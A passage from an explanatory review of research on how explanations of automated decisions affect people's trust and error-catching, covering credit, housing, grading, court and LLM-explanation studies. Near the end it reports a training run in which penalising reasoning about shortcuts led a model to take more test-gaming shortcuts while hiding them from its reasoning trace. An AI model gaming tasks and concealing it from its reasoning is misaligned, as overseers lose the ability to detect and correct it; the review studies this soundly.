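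"Medium" also means something different in each of these experiments. For Bo and colleagues, it meant explanations that covered a group of houses rather than one house or all of them. For Kulesza and colleagues, it meant a mixture of medium soundness and completeness, and for Blom and colleagues, it referred to the number of steps in an argument. A designer told to choose a medium level could therefore shorten an explanation, make it less precise or narrow its scope, and these changes have different effects. The results better support the narrower advice to keep an overview of the process and the reasons that connect the evidence to the outcome, and to cut repetition first.

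It is less certain how far even the measured results apply to people without technical training, because Bo and colleagues included only people who could show that they knew how to use the formulas. Of the 496 people who took the screening questions, 336 failed.

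## Does a more detailed explanation help people catch a wrong decision?

Someone can understand how a system works and still miss a mistake in its decisions. Rosa's lender might have copied a missed payment from another customer's file, or its formula might be bad at predicting whether people like her repay. Asking her to predict the formula's next score would not show whether she could notice either problem.

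*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 8,860 adults that tested whether people notice such mistakes. The researchers came from the University of Warwick and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. People who learned more about how a credit algorithm worked were less likely to challenge some of its bad decisions, although more of them felt confident about challenging one.

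### Five credit card applications

Participants imagined applying for a credit card five times, as a different person each time. Each time, they saw the person's profile, which they were told to treat as true, and a message from the lender giving its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. They were warned that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for each correct answer.

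The researchers built the algorithm from credit records held by the FCA. It was a small decision tree that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random:

- **Data available:** six facts the lender held about the applicant, such as income and late payments, with the source of each and the average for past applicants.
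- **Features that mattered:** only the facts the algorithm had used for this applicant, with the importance of each and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- **Both:** the facts the algorithm had used, with their importance, effect, source and average.
- **Both plus the exact rule:** the same table, followed by the rule that had produced the decision.

The algorithm got two of the five applications right. It accepted someone with no late payments or debts in collection, and rejected someone who had four debts in collection and was using 96 per cent of their credit limit. The other three were rejections that the researchers had designed to be wrong:

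- **Wrong data.** The profile showed no debts in collection, but the lender's message listed one.
- **Overreliance on one feature.** The applicant earned £180,000, had no late payments and was using 11 per cent of their credit limit. The algorithm rejected them for a single debt in collection and considered nothing else.
- **Ignoring a relevant feature.** The applicant earned £280,000, but the algorithm never looked at income. It rejected them because they had one late payment, had paid off only 2 per cent of their credit and were using 80 per cent of their limit.

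Participants could find the first mistake by comparing the message with the profile. They had no such check for the other two, because the algorithm had followed its rule correctly. They had to decide for themselves that the rule was bad.

### What people caught and what they missed

The first column of figures shows the percentage for the data-only group, and the other columns show how many percentage points above or below it each of the other groups was. Differences of two points or more are statistically significant.

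| | Data available | Features that mattered | Both | Both plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judged correctly** | | | | |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignoring a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
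| **Understanding and attitudes** | | | | |
| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Knew what role the algorithm played | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

About half of the data-only group challenged the rejection of the applicant who earned £280,000, compared with fewer than a third of those who saw the exact rule. But people who saw more detailed explanations were much better at naming the most important feature. On a comprehension test built around that question, the explanations that made people worst at catching bad rules would have scored best.

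The overall scores are less impressive than they look because three of the four rejections were wrong. A participant who challenged every rejection without reading the explanation would have scored 80 per cent, and only the data-only group did better. That group accepted the correct rejection about as often as the others did, so its score didn't come from challenging everything. But the correctly rejected applicant was an obvious risk, and the groups might have differed on a borderline case.

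False trust was also higher in the group with the exact rule. If "I don't know" counts as accepting a wrong decision, about 38 per cent of the decisions that group accepted were wrong, compared with about 29 per cent in the data-only group.

People who challenged a decision also picked a reason from a list, and the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many picked the right one. For the wrong data, 69 per cent of challengers in the data-only group picked the right reason, compared with 78 to 80 per cent in the other groups. Multiplied by the share who challenged, these figures mean that about 64 per cent of the data-only group both caught and identified the mistake, against about 75 per cent of the others. The more focused explanations therefore helped with this mistake more than you would think from the table. The data-only group did better on the ignored feature,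 which about 31 per cent of them caught and identified, compared with about 15 per cent of the others.

### The effect of the exact rule

The last two groups saw identical messages except for the rule. The researchers assigned people at random, so any difference between these groups beyond chance must come from the rule. Comparing the data-only group with the group that saw everything would not isolate the rule's effect, because their explanations differed in several ways.

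Adding the rule did not change how people judged the two correct decisions. It reduced the share who caught the error from 95 to 93 per cent when the data was wrong, from 71 to 59 per cent when the algorithm relied too much on one feature, and from 36 to 31 per cent when it ignored a feature. In the overreliance case, the added rule was one sentence saying that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debts in collection (in practice, one or more).

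The rule also seems to have misled people about who makes the decisions. Every message explained that the algorithm only helps staff find risky applications and makes no decisions on its own. People who saw the rule were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the answer consistent with this than people who saw the same explanation without the rule. One likely reason is that the rule ended with the words "then Reject the application", which sounds like a machine making the decision.

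An exact rule is best at exposing decisions that break it. The algorithm followed its own rule in all three cases, so the experiment can't show whether people would use the rule to catch such mistakes.

### Why more information might make people worse

Belton and colleagues suggest that a mistake may be harder to spot when there is more to read. They also suggest that people who see the algorithm's logic may start checking whether the algorithm followed it, and stop asking whether the logic is any good. The FCA's web page about the research, *Credit where credit is due*, describes the pattern as unexpected, so both hypotheses were proposed after the results were known.

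The amount of text explains the wrong-data result fairly well. In that case the data-only table had six rows and the others had one, so the incorrect entry stood out more in the one-row tables. But the tables had the same numbers of rows as before in the overreliance case, and people who saw the single row did worse. It is also hard to believe that one extra sentence hid the mistake from 12 per cent of people.

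The second hypothesis fits better. Someone who reads that the algorithm rejects anyone with a debt in collection, and sees that this applicant has one, can feel they have checked the decision. That would also explain why people felt more confident while doing worse. However, the experiment did not record what people checked.

The data-only group may also have done best because of how its explanation was worded. Its table put the applicant's income of £180,000 next to an average of £43,166 for past applicants. The message also warned that the algorithm doesn't always consider all the information in the table, which nearly describes the mistake. The other groups could see the income in the profile, but their explanations left it out and gave no such warning. These differences could explain much of the gap between the data-only group and the rest, but not the effect of adding the rule.

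Some people may also have understood the rule and accepted it as the lender's policy. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it didn't match their prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. A participant could reasonably think a lender is entitled to turn away anyone with a debt in collection, or that someone who has paid off 2 per cent of their credit is a risk whatever their salary. That participant would be disagreeing with the researchers more than failing to notice a mistake.

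Whether a reader catches a bad rule depends on what they already believe a good decision would be. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people notice errors when an explanation conflicts with their intuitions, so explanations don't help when those intuitions are wrong. Even when the intuitions are right, an explanation may show only that the model makes mistakes about some people similar to the applicant. Most models make such mistakes, so this is weak evidence that the decision about the applicant should change.

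### What the credit experiment leaves open

The experiment had no group without an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought that asking people to judge decisions with no information about how the lender had made them would reveal little. As a result, the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none, only that some were worse than a plain table of data.

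The applicants were invented, and participants had only small payments at stake. A real applicant knows their own finances, badly wants the card and may be quicker to object. The algorithm was also much simpler than many commercial systems, with a rule that fitted into a sentence or two. Each mistake had only one example, so the results for "ignoring a relevant feature" come from a single case, a high earner with a nearly full credit card. The data table might have helped participants even less if the applicant's unusual circumstances had been less striking than a salary of £280,000.

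The researchers therefore present the result as a reason to test explanations in the setting where people will use them, which UK rules already require firms to do in some cases. They don't claim that lenders should send every customer a table of data.

### Flats with too many bathrooms

The experiment most like this one comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021), which covers four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and was either clear, with its formula on the screen, or a black box that gave only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each flat, and all four versions of the model gave the same prediction for nearly every flat.

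The clear two-feature model was easy to follow:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model works tolerably for ordinary flats, but it prices an invented flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1,516,000. It would price the same flat with one bathroom at $816,000. The $700,000 difference is for two extra bathrooms that hardly anyone living in a one-bedroom flat would want.

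People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

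| Experiment | People | What was different | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with a clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Worse with a clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual flats | Worse with a clear model if there was no warning; no significant difference with one |

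Unlike the credit experiment, the first two experiments also had a comparison group that saw no model. These people made larger errors than those with a model on ordinary flats, but came closer to the true price on a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. Some of the harm therefore came from the model's figure itself, which pulled people's estimates upwards whether or not they could see the formula.

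Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people failed to notice how odd the flat was because the formula overloaded them. The results for the clear eight-feature model support this, since it put the most numbers on the screen and did worst on several measures. But the fourth experiment used only two-feature models, and three numbers in a formula are not much to take in. The formula may instead have drawn people's attention away from the flat. This explanation is close to the idea that people check the rule instead of the decision, and the two are hard to separate here.

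In the warning, the researchers told people that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. The warning helped, but it also identified the problem for them. A real system would need to recognise unusual cases before it could warn anyone, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do this. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

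People in both sets of experiments learned how a model worked but didn't get better at noticing when it was wrong. In both, the model had applied its rule correctly, but the rule handled the case badly. Together, the experiments are good evidence that showing people how a model works doesn't reliably help them catch this kind of mistake, and can make it harder to catch.

### Later tests

A smaller experiment found a similar effect without showing anyone a rule. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

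The 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. Another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The researchers chose extra information that was true but useless for judging whether the model was fair. People who saw all of it accepted 89.3 per cent of the model's mistakes, compared with 75.3 per cent in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the full rule.

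This supports the idea that the sheer quantity of material can do harm, at least when someone has picked it to impress. If Correll and colleagues had instead given participants the exact rule, that the model fails all Black men and passes everyone else, most would surely have objected, because people immediately recognize that rule as wrong. But few people have a firm view on how a lender should weigh a debt in collection against a high salary. An exact rule may therefore expose a mistake when readers already have a standard to judge it by, and discourage them from looking for one when they don't. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

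Comparing cases can provide such a standard. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) used a loan model that favoured men. One display showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan. The study reports that comprehension and trust moved in opposite directions, as one would hope with a biased model.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) included the missing comparison groups. In its experiment, 288 people decided on eight loan applications, three of which the AI got wrong. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations showing how much each feature had contributed did not significantly improve decisions, and neither did rules. These rules only approximated the model near each case,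 unlike the exact rules in the FCA experiment. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Counterfactual explanations did better in an exploratory analysis, even though people found them harder to understand. Cau and Spano conclude that these explanations improved decisions overall but sometimes confused people when the AI was right. Their figures suggest that nearly all of the benefit came from people rejecting the AI's mistakes. The estimated benefit was 0.87 (in log-odds, where zero means no effect), and the adjustment for cases where the AI was right was −0.84, which almost cancels it. This reading assumes that the analysis used cases where the AI was wrong as its baseline, which fits the numbers but isn't spelled out in the paper. The result would be important if a larger experiment designed to test it found the same.

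An explanation can also make a prediction more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when a neutral written explanation came with them. Following the AI more often improves decisions when it is right and makes them worse when it is wrong.

The most encouraging result comes from a pilot with 42 people, reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model on too little data so that it would make implausible predictions, such as more bicycle rentals in high winds. They told participants that the model was flawed and showed them how each feature affected its predictions. Participants then practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the true figure after each. On new cases without this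 feedback, they were off by 99 rentals on average, while the model was off by 121. They also identified where the model went wrong 33 per cent of the time, about twice as often as by guessing.

Everyone in the pilot saw the charts, so the improvement may have come more from the warning, the practice or ordinary knowledge of cycling than from the charts. But the pilot does show that lay people can catch a model's mistakes when they expect them and have seen examples. A loan officer could get that kind of practice, unlike an applicant who receives one letter.

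For an applicant, the best explanation also depends on which mistake the lender made. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. If somebody else's missed payment were in Rosa's file, a list of her data would lead her to suspect it, but a letter giving only her debt target would not.

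## How does the level of explanation change trust?

Most people who receive an automated decision can't check it themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust it. Cheng and colleagues found that trust in an admissions algorithm was much the same whichever explanation people saw, but their participants had not applied to the programme. People with a stake in the decision may react differently, particularly if it goes against them.

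### A disappointing grade, explained three ways

Students in a university class were upset that some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically to make them fair, but got upset again when the instructor showed them the original grades as well as the adjusted ones. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) turned this sequence into an experiment in an online course where students graded one another's essays.

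The 103 students also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. Software combined their classmates' grades and corrected for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Each student then saw a final grade with one of three explanations, chosen at random. They rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

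| Explanation | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Low:** the grade, and a statement that it came from classmates | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| **Medium:** also that a statistical procedure adjusts for graders' bias and accuracy | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| **High:** also each classmate's original grade and how the software adjusted it | 3.89 | 2.77 |

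Disappointed students trusted the grading much less than the others did when they received the low or high explanation, but the medium explanation eliminated this gap. Kizilcec explains this with procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure behind it was fair. The medium explanation gave students a reason to think so because it presented the adjustment as a correction for bias. Kizilcec suggests that an explanation may need to give people such a reason to gain their trust.

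Adding the original grades undid the gain, possibly because they confused students, who rated their understanding lower with the high explanation than with the medium one. The grades may also have drawn attention away from the procedure and back to the disappointing result. For example, a student who learns that one classmate graded the essay far lower than the others did may resent that grade. The ratings of understanding aren't enough to tell whether students were confused because, as Kizilcec points out, disappointed students may have said they didn't understand the grading to protect their self-image.

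The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The published statistics imply that only about 20 disappointed students saw the low explanation and about 15 saw the high one. The gap also closed partly because trust was 0.48 points lower among satisfied students with the medium explanation than with the low one, while it was 0.70 points higher among disappointed students. Kizilcec tested the gap at each level but did not compare the disappointed students across levels. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that their 0.70-point gain could be due to chance, while their 0.95-point drop from medium to high is less likely to be.

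Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency. But the medium explanation described a procedure, while the high one added data about the result, so the two differed in kind as well as in amount. A longer account of the procedure might have produced as much trust as the short one. The students who trusted the grading least had also received the only explanation that would have let them spot a careless grader or question an adjustment.

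### Numbers that people can't interpret

The original grades lowered trust, but numbers can also impress people who don't understand them. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) asked 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no AI background to imagine being trapped on another planet, where three robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch them food. Participants watched videos of each robot succeeding and failing.

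All three robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves. One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves, such as "I will stand still." The third displayed a column of unlabelled numbers, which were the algorithm's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. Participants weren't told what the numbers meant. They then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each one seemed, how much confidence they had in it, and how willing they would be to give it another chance after it failed.

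The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign of a logical method. They also thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, although the numbers don't show why the algorithm rates one move above another. A few guessed correctly what the numbers were, but others trusted them even though they couldn't follow them.

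On every measure except intelligence, people without an AI background preferred the robot that announced its moves over the one that gave numbers. They had no clear favourite among the three robots for intelligence. Some thought the robot that gave numbers must be intelligent because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Participants also liked the plain announcements because they could see the robot doing what it said it would, a reason the designers had not expected.

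The robots behaved identically, so the faith in numbers was unwarranted, as Ehsan and colleagues say. So was the preference for the robot that gave reasons, which participants ranked highest overall. A separate language program had written those reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud. The reasons may well have been easier to follow, but they were not evidence that this robot was better at fetching food.

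Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so a slight preference would look the same as a strong one. The study also didn't measure whether anyone would act on these impressions. Still, it gives us a reason not to assume that technical training protects people from being impressed by numbers. A loan officer with a statistics degree could be as impressed by "risk: 0.794" as an applicant who doesn't understand it.

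### Does the style of an explanation make a decision seem fairer?

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues tested how four styles of explanation affected people's sense of justice. In one of their invented cases, a car insurer refused Sarah its cheapest rate.

| Style | What the insurer tells Sarah |
|---|---|
| Influence of each feature | Her night driving and mileage raised her predicted risk, while her age and experience lowered it |
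| Counterfactual | She would have qualified if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night |
| Similar case | A past customer much like her, Claire, had an accident within a year |
| Group statistics | 29 per cent of female drivers qualified, and 31 per cent of drivers in their thirties |

In one online experiment, 325 people each read 12 cases about loans, promotions, insurance or frozen bank accounts. Each participant saw one of four explanation styles throughout, or no explanation. They rated whether the process was fair, whether the factors were appropriate and whether the person in the case deserved the outcome. The style made little difference to their ratings, with a couple of exceptions. But in another experiment, where 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant, they judged decisions explained by a similar case to be less fair than decisions explained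 by a counterfactual.

Interviews with 19 other people suggest why. One objected that Joel's poor performance didn't mean Jing would perform poorly. The same participant approved of a lender that turned down an applicant but told him what would have got him the loan: "reject him, but give him alternatives." Others disliked any judgement based on statistics about other people.

Most applicants receive one letter in one style, so the first experiment probably predicts their reactions better. The second is closer to the situation of someone who applies to several lenders. Neither experiment shows whether explaining a decision makes it seem fairer than not explaining it, because the published tests compare the four styles only with one another.

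The unpopular style also gave people important information. Any system that learns from past customers bases its decisions about new ones on how the past ones turned out, whether or not the explanation mentions it. People can see this in the story about Claire but not in the counterfactual. An insurer that picks whichever style people find fairest could therefore hide what they object to. Binns and colleagues worry about styles that inflate people's sense of justice by playing on their biases, and choosing a style this way could do that without saying anything false.

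### Accepting an unfavourable court ruling

Trust matters more when it affects whether someone uses a legal remedy. The November 2026 ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked (a process explanation), others read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation.

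With an explanation, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and to 4.33 with the outcome explanation, so they were still more inclined to appeal than not, but less strongly.

One reading is that people accept losing if they think the process was fair. Research on courts without AI offers good support for this. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling than people who experienced an unfair one. The effect was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, among people who attributed the outcome to external causes. If this reading is right, people who get an explanation avoid the cost and strain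 of a pointless appeal.

The other reading is that some people give up a remedy they need. Appeals exist partly because courts make mistakes, and a wrong ruling can come with a clear, courteous explanation. For illustration, suppose 100 people lose their cases, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly, and 60 per cent of each group would appeal without an explanation. If an explanation lowers this to 45 per cent in each group, unjustified appeals fall from 48 to 36, but unchallenged wrong rulings rise from 8 to 11. Any explanation that discourages both groups equally would have the same two effects.

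To decide between the readings, researchers would have to give some people a correct ruling and others a flawed one, and see whether the explanation discourages appeals only against the correct ruling. The press release mentions no such comparison, but it reports that a feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. This fits the first reading because respect is part of a fair process, and the second because a court can show respect in an explanation that doesn't help people find a mistake. The two explanations had similar effects on the intention to appeal despite their differences, which suggests that receiving an explanation may have mattered more than its content.

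The credit card experiment gives some reason to worry about the second reading, because its more informative explanations made people more confident about disagreeing but less likely to challenge some bad decisions. But a real litigant might behave differently from someone imagining a ruling, and would often have a lawyer to look for grounds for appeal.

### How large is the effect across studies?

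In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The confidence interval was 0.174 to 0.218. They call the relationship moderate in some parts of the paper and weak in others. "Weak" seems more accurate, since a correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

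Results varied widely between studies, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect of any one explanation, even though its interval is narrow. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review of 20 papers on explainability, also found mixed results. Explanations increased trust in several studies, especially in complex visual tasks, but in others they slowed people down or left trust unchanged. Showing several types of explanation at once took more mental effort. According to a review summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tended to increase clinicians' trust, while explanations that were confusing or didn't suit the task could reduce it.

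The format may matter less. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people's total trust scores rose after they received an explanation, whether it used rules, pictures or ordinary language. With rules, the average rose from 56.4 to 59.9. None of these results shows which level of abstraction produces the most trust, because the reviews group together very different kinds of explanation.

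The effect on decisions seems to be smaller. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments in which 7,706 people classified cases using an AI's advice, either with or without explanations. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations on average. This means a random person given explanations would do better than a random person not given them about 52 or 53 per cent of the time. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that listed influential features, gave similar examples or described counterfactuals.

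A correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations if it came from experiments with two groups of equal size. Some of the studies probably had other designs, and the two meta-analyses cover different research, so the comparison with accuracy is only rough. But if the true figures are close to these, explanations increase people's trust in a system considerably more than they improve how well people use it.

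### Is trust a sensible goal?

There is a reasonable case for increasing trust. People who refuse to use a reliable system don't benefit from it, and students who think a fair grading system is rigged may drop out of a course. Courts and public agencies also depend on people accepting decisions they dislike. People value being treated with respect even when it doesn't change the outcome.

An explanation can raise people's trust in an AI system whether or not the system deserves it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) disputes the common assumption that explanations help people trust a system the right amount. It cites research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. It recommends making people check the output, for instance by asking them why the AI's recommendation might be wrong.

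Distrust can also be useful. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked claims using an AI that offered a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (correlation 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." These correlations are small and don't prove that trust made people careless, but they are a good reason not to treat every rise in trust as an improvement.

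Some researchers measure trust by how often people rely on the system instead of using questionnaires. Röber and colleagues did this in their experiment on house prices because they considered self-reported trust unreliable. People who saw counterfactual ranges relied on the AI more, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the houses. Measuring behaviour is an improvement, but relying on a system more often is only good if its advice is right.

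Appropriate reliance is therefore a better goal for practitioners, but it can also reward an explanation that is merely persuasive, like version A in the invented bank test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of AI advice and 3.8 with another. People followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations, up from 69.9 per cent without. There was no significant difference between the explanations' effects on following correct and incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* takes this as a sign that explanations did not measurably weaken people's ability to overrule the AI, but the result is equally compatible with explanations making people follow all advice a little more.

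Appropriate reliance also doesn't quite fit affected people, since Rosa doesn't choose whether her lender relies on its formula. She can choose whether to accept the refusal or challenge it, so the equivalent goal is for her to accept correct decisions and challenge wrong ones. A lender can test for this by putting mistakes in some of its sample letters.

Trust is still worth measuring, because a fall in trust can be a sign that people find a system unfair or feel that nobody is listening to them. But it shouldn't be the target, because one of the easiest ways to raise it is to leave out whatever people might object to. If applicants trust a lender more after it rewrites its letters, the lender should check whether applicants with a mistake in their file still complain.

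## What changes when the system explains itself in fluent language?

Rosa's lender can check every sentence of a refusal letter against its formula. If the letter includes a missed payment as a reason, somebody can point to the 30 points. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have no formula that a person could read in this way. They use billions of learned parameters to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they can produce an explanation as easily as an answer. The explanation is usually clear and grammatical, which avoids many of the problems that health workers had with coloured patches on a photograph, but an unsound explanation usually reads just as well as a sound one.

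Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads Rosa's application and recommends refusing it. The loan officer might see any of these beside the recommendation:

| What the officer sees | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "Debt 15, income 36, so over 40 per cent. Wait, was the missed payment recent? Yes. So..." | The model writes it before the answer |
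| Reasoning summary | "I compared debt with income and took a recent missed payment into account." | Usually a second model shortens the trace |
| Justification written afterwards | "Refusal is appropriate because the applicant's debt is high for her income." | A model receives the answer and instructions to defend it |
| Arguments for and against | "For refusal: high debt. Against: four years of credit history and only one missed payment." | A model receives the answer and instructions to argue both ways |
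| Confidence figure | "Refuse: 87%" | The model calculates a probability for each possible answer, or writes a figure when asked |

Most users never see a full trace from the best-known models. As Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead.

### Why the text may not match the computation

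A model takes its trace as input when it writes the answer, so the trace can affect the answer. But the trace may leave out other things that affected the answer. Palod and colleagues cite experiments showing that traces can lead to correct answers without having any meaning a person could follow, and others that found only a loose connection between the correctness of a trace and that of its answer. Some newer models may also do part of the work outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses such a technique.

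Training can also change what a trace mentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

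Suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. About 89 of the first 100 would appear in the traces, but only about 80 of the later 126. Someone who relied on the traces would think that shortcuts had fallen by about 10 per cent when they had risen by 26 per cent. This is a rough illustration, because Google measured the signs of shortcuts and the share missing from the traces separately. The traces were still worth reading, since nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts appeared in them even at the end, but a trace with no sign of a shortcut is weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

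A summary can also lose information that was in the trace. In an example from Palod and colleagues, a model solves a calculus problem. The trace includes a question about whether a rule the model uses is always valid, a new derivation of that rule, and line-by-line working for the rest of the problem. The summary states the rule as a fact and replaces most of the remaining work with the words "after performing the necessary calculations". A reader would need those calculations to check the answer.

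A justification written afterwards may have no connection to the original computation. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a different model wrote the justifications. It received the question and the answer, but not the trace, and was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The arguments for and against came from a similar process. The case against the calculus answer, which was right, listed mistakes that somebody could make with this method, but none that were in the solution.

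A confidence figure can help someone decide how closely to check a model's answer, though it doesn't describe how the model reached it. According to research that Palod and colleagues cite, the confidence a model states when asked is often too high, particularly on questions that need specialised knowledge. A probability the model calculates comes more directly from the computation, but it can also be high when the answer is wrong.

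### Eight exam problems

Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues tested this with high-school graduates recruited online, 25 for each of five versions of the experiment. Each person judged answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Four of the eight answers were right. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but probably couldn't solve such hard problems, so they had to rely on what they read. They earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

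| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | All judgements correct | Text rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

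(The paper gives slightly different accuracy figures in different places. These are the ones that match its acceptance rates.)

People who saw only the answer did hardly better than the 50 per cent correct judgements expected from guessing. Even people who saw arguments on both sides accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

People who read the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The one-sided justification fits that conclusion a little better, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but it raised acceptance of right ones by 14.

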